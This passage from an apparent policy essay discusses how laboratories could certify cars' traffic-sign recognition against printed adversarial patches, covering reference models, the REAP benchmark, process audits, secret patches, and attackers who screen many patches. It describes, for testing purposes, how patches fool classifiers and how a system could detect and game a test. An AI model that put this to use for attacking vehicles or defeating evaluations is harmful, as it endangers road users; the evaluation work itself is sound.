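Neither rule accounts for the faded print. The laboratory can detect the fading by testing a reference model with the same print in the same session. Suppose the good print fools the reference model in 90% of runs and the faded one in only 30%. The laboratory could divide the car's failure rate by the reference model's, which gives 20/90, or 0.22, for the good print and 5/30, or 0.17, for the faded one. These ratios are much closer than the car's failure rates of 20% and 5%, so using the ratio removes part of the effect of print quality.

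Dividing the tested model's fooling rate by the reference model's rate cannot be relied on to remove all the variation between prints. A loss of colour may affect one model more than the other, and the ratio is unstable when the reference rate is small and uncertain. The reference model's result works better as a condition for a valid test. If the patch fools the reference model in fewer than, say, 80% of runs, the laboratory discards the session and replaces the print. The 80% is a guess, which laboratories would have to check by comparing their results.

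*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports that LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, two small classifiers that researchers often attack, are significantly more susceptible than general-purpose designs. If the reference model is this susceptible, a worn or badly printed patch might still fool it, and the session would count as valid even though the patch had become too weak to challenge a modern car. A scheme should also use at least one stronger detector and record how much the patch lowers that detector's confidence, since a yes/no result may stay the same while the patch fades.

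A valid session can rule out a faulty print, but it can't rule out that a patch failed to transfer, so a pass still applies only to the patches tested.

### A digital benchmark with physical spot checks

Thousands of digital tests cost less than one afternoon on a track, and two laboratories with the same files should get the same answer. The closest existing tool for traffic signs is REAP, short for "realistic adversarial patch", which Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues published in 2023. It contains street photographs of more than 14,000 signs. For each sign, it stores one transformation that fits a patch to the sign's position and angle, and another that adjusts the patch to the light in the photograph, so a program can paste any patch into all these scenes fairly realistically.

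Hingun and colleagues concluded from their experiments that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested, and that an attack's success in simpler simulations did not predict how well it worked under realistic conditions. The second conclusion is a strong reason not to set a pass/fail limit for vehicles using a digital attack like the one in the German audit. A classifier that scores 21% under PGD could do much better or worse against a printed patch.

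If REAP's 14,000 signs were independent, chance would add less than half a percentage point of uncertainty to a 95% recognition rate. REAP also covers far more streets, angles and kinds of weather than a test track. But its photographs do not come from the tested car's camera, and its patches are never printed. It also scores single pictures, so it cannot show what a car would store or display during an approach. To use it, a laboratory would need the manufacturer to provide the recognition model or a way to inject pictures.

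Physical spot checks can show whether the digital results hold for the car. The laboratory would choose a few positions in advance, including some where the benchmark predicts failure, and compare the prediction with the measurement at each one. Comparing only the averages can hide errors that cancel out, as happened in Yuan and Zhang's reconstruction. A handful of checks cannot replace the main test, because ten successful runs out of ten show only that the true success rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

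*MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and can pass the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. This could make it easier for a laboratory to compare simulated and real behaviour, but the physical part would still need the controls for print, light and position.

The digital part is best for choosing patches and positions for the track. A limit on the digital score could be added later, if spot checks on several car models show that cars with higher scores also do better on the road.

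### Auditing the process

Current rules favour audited process evidence. An auditor checks whether the manufacturer considered adversarial patches, tested its defences, monitors cars on the road and repeats the tests after updates. This approach covers attacks that no fixed test includes, and it continues after approval, whereas a track test assesses one software version on one day.

The weakness of a process audit is that a manufacturer can follow a careful process and still build a vulnerable car. The auditor may not notice the vulnerability if no one is required to test the car with an adversarial patch. Two auditors could also judge the same documents differently, and their disagreement is harder to measure than a difference between two recognition rates.

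The certificate should state exactly which product the evidence covers. GlobalPlatform's slide deck *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) suggests SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices, because it can certify one well-defined AI component and its tested configuration. According to the slides, the fuller Common Criteria evaluation may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. For a patch test, the configuration should include the camera and its image processing as well as the model's weights.

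A scheme could require the process evidence from every manufacturer and use the track test to check it. Before the first run, the auditor would ask the manufacturer to predict the recognition rate against the test patches. A large gap between the prediction and the result would be a reason to examine the rest of the evidence more closely, even if the car passed.

### Training for the test

A manufacturer can train its model on a published patch without making the car any safer against other patches. The car might also detect the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A car could recognise a patch test from clues such as an empty track and a sign passed dozens of times at the same speed.

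Testing with secret patches as strong as the published one can reveal that a car was trained on the published patch. Suppose a car recognises the sign in 30 of 30 runs with the published patch and 22 of 30 with a secret one. If the car were equally good against both, it would do at least this much better against the published patch only about 0.2% of the time. The result would be strong evidence that the car's resistance does not extend beyond the known pattern, although a badly matched secret patch could also produce it.

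Secret patches don't stay secret for long, because the car films them in every run. A laboratory can switch off the car's data connection and keep the manufacturer's staff away from the recordings, but it should assume that a patch is known once it has been on the track. The scheme therefore needs a steady supply of new patches. These vary somewhat in strength, which makes results less reproducible. The trade-off seems worthwhile, because laboratories learn little about the car from a patch it has memorised, even if their results agree perfectly.

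The most demanding test would compute a new patch on the car's own model. No manufacturer could train against that patch in advance, and it would not need to transfer from another model. But each car would face a different pattern, and two laboratories might find patches of different strength for the same car. The scheme could fix the effort instead of the patch, including the starting seeds, the number of optimisation steps and the area the patch may cover. Security evaluators already do something similar when they rate attacks by the time, skill and equipment required.

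Manufacturers could also repeat the test until they pass. A car with a true recognition rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-run plan once, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A scheme should register every test before it starts, count abandoned tests, and allow a repeat only after the manufacturer has changed something.

### When the print is too poor

The reference model and central printing should catch most of the weak prints that would let a vulnerable car pass. But a fault might make the patch less effective against the car without making it less effective against the reference model, for example if the car's camera is more sensitive to a particular colour. If the manufacturer supplies a camera of the same type as the car's, the laboratory can look for such faults by also photographing the article with it. About once a year, the scheme could also have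 each laboratory test a car already known to be vulnerable. A laboratory that passes that car should stop issuing certificates until it finds out why.

### An attacker who keeps trying

The most serious objection is that an attacker does not have to accept an average result. Someone who prints twenty different patches needs only one that works. If each has an independent 5% chance of fooling a particular car model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The attacker can try them privately on a parked or rented car and put up only the best one.

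An average success rate can be misleading. On the one production car that Wang and colleagues fooled, two of the six stop-sign patches always worked and the other four never did. The average was 33%, but an attacker who knew which patches worked would use one of those.

Even a low failure rate per run can produce many failures when many cars pass the same patch. If 1,000 cars of one model pass it in a day and each has a 98% chance of recognising the sign, about 20 will miss the sign. If the model only just meets a 90% limit, about 100 will. A limit on the rate per run covers only a single drive past the sign, so the regulator also has to decide how many failures at a busy junction would be acceptable.

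A scheme can better reflect the attacker's view by judging each car by the patch that works best against it. The laboratory should screen the patches first, then retest the most successful ones and count only the new runs. Suppose it screens 20 patches three times each, and all of them have a true success rate of 10%. There is a 43% chance that at least one will succeed two or three times by luck. Reporting that patch's screening rate of 67% or 100% would greatly exaggerate the danger.

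A pass/fail test has to specify how many patches a laboratory tries. A laboratory that tries 50 will usually find a stronger patch than one that tries five, so their verdicts may differ even if every measurement is accurate.

Sample size matters more when the car must pass against several patches. If a car recognises the sign 98% of the time with each of five patches, it has only a 5% chance of passing all five separate 29-run tests. With the 76-run plan, which allows three failures, the chance is 71%, but the five tests would need 380 runs, or about 19 hours of driving. A laboratory can reduce the driving time by screening the patches indoors on the car's own model, if the manufacturer gives access, and taking only the strongest one or two to the track.
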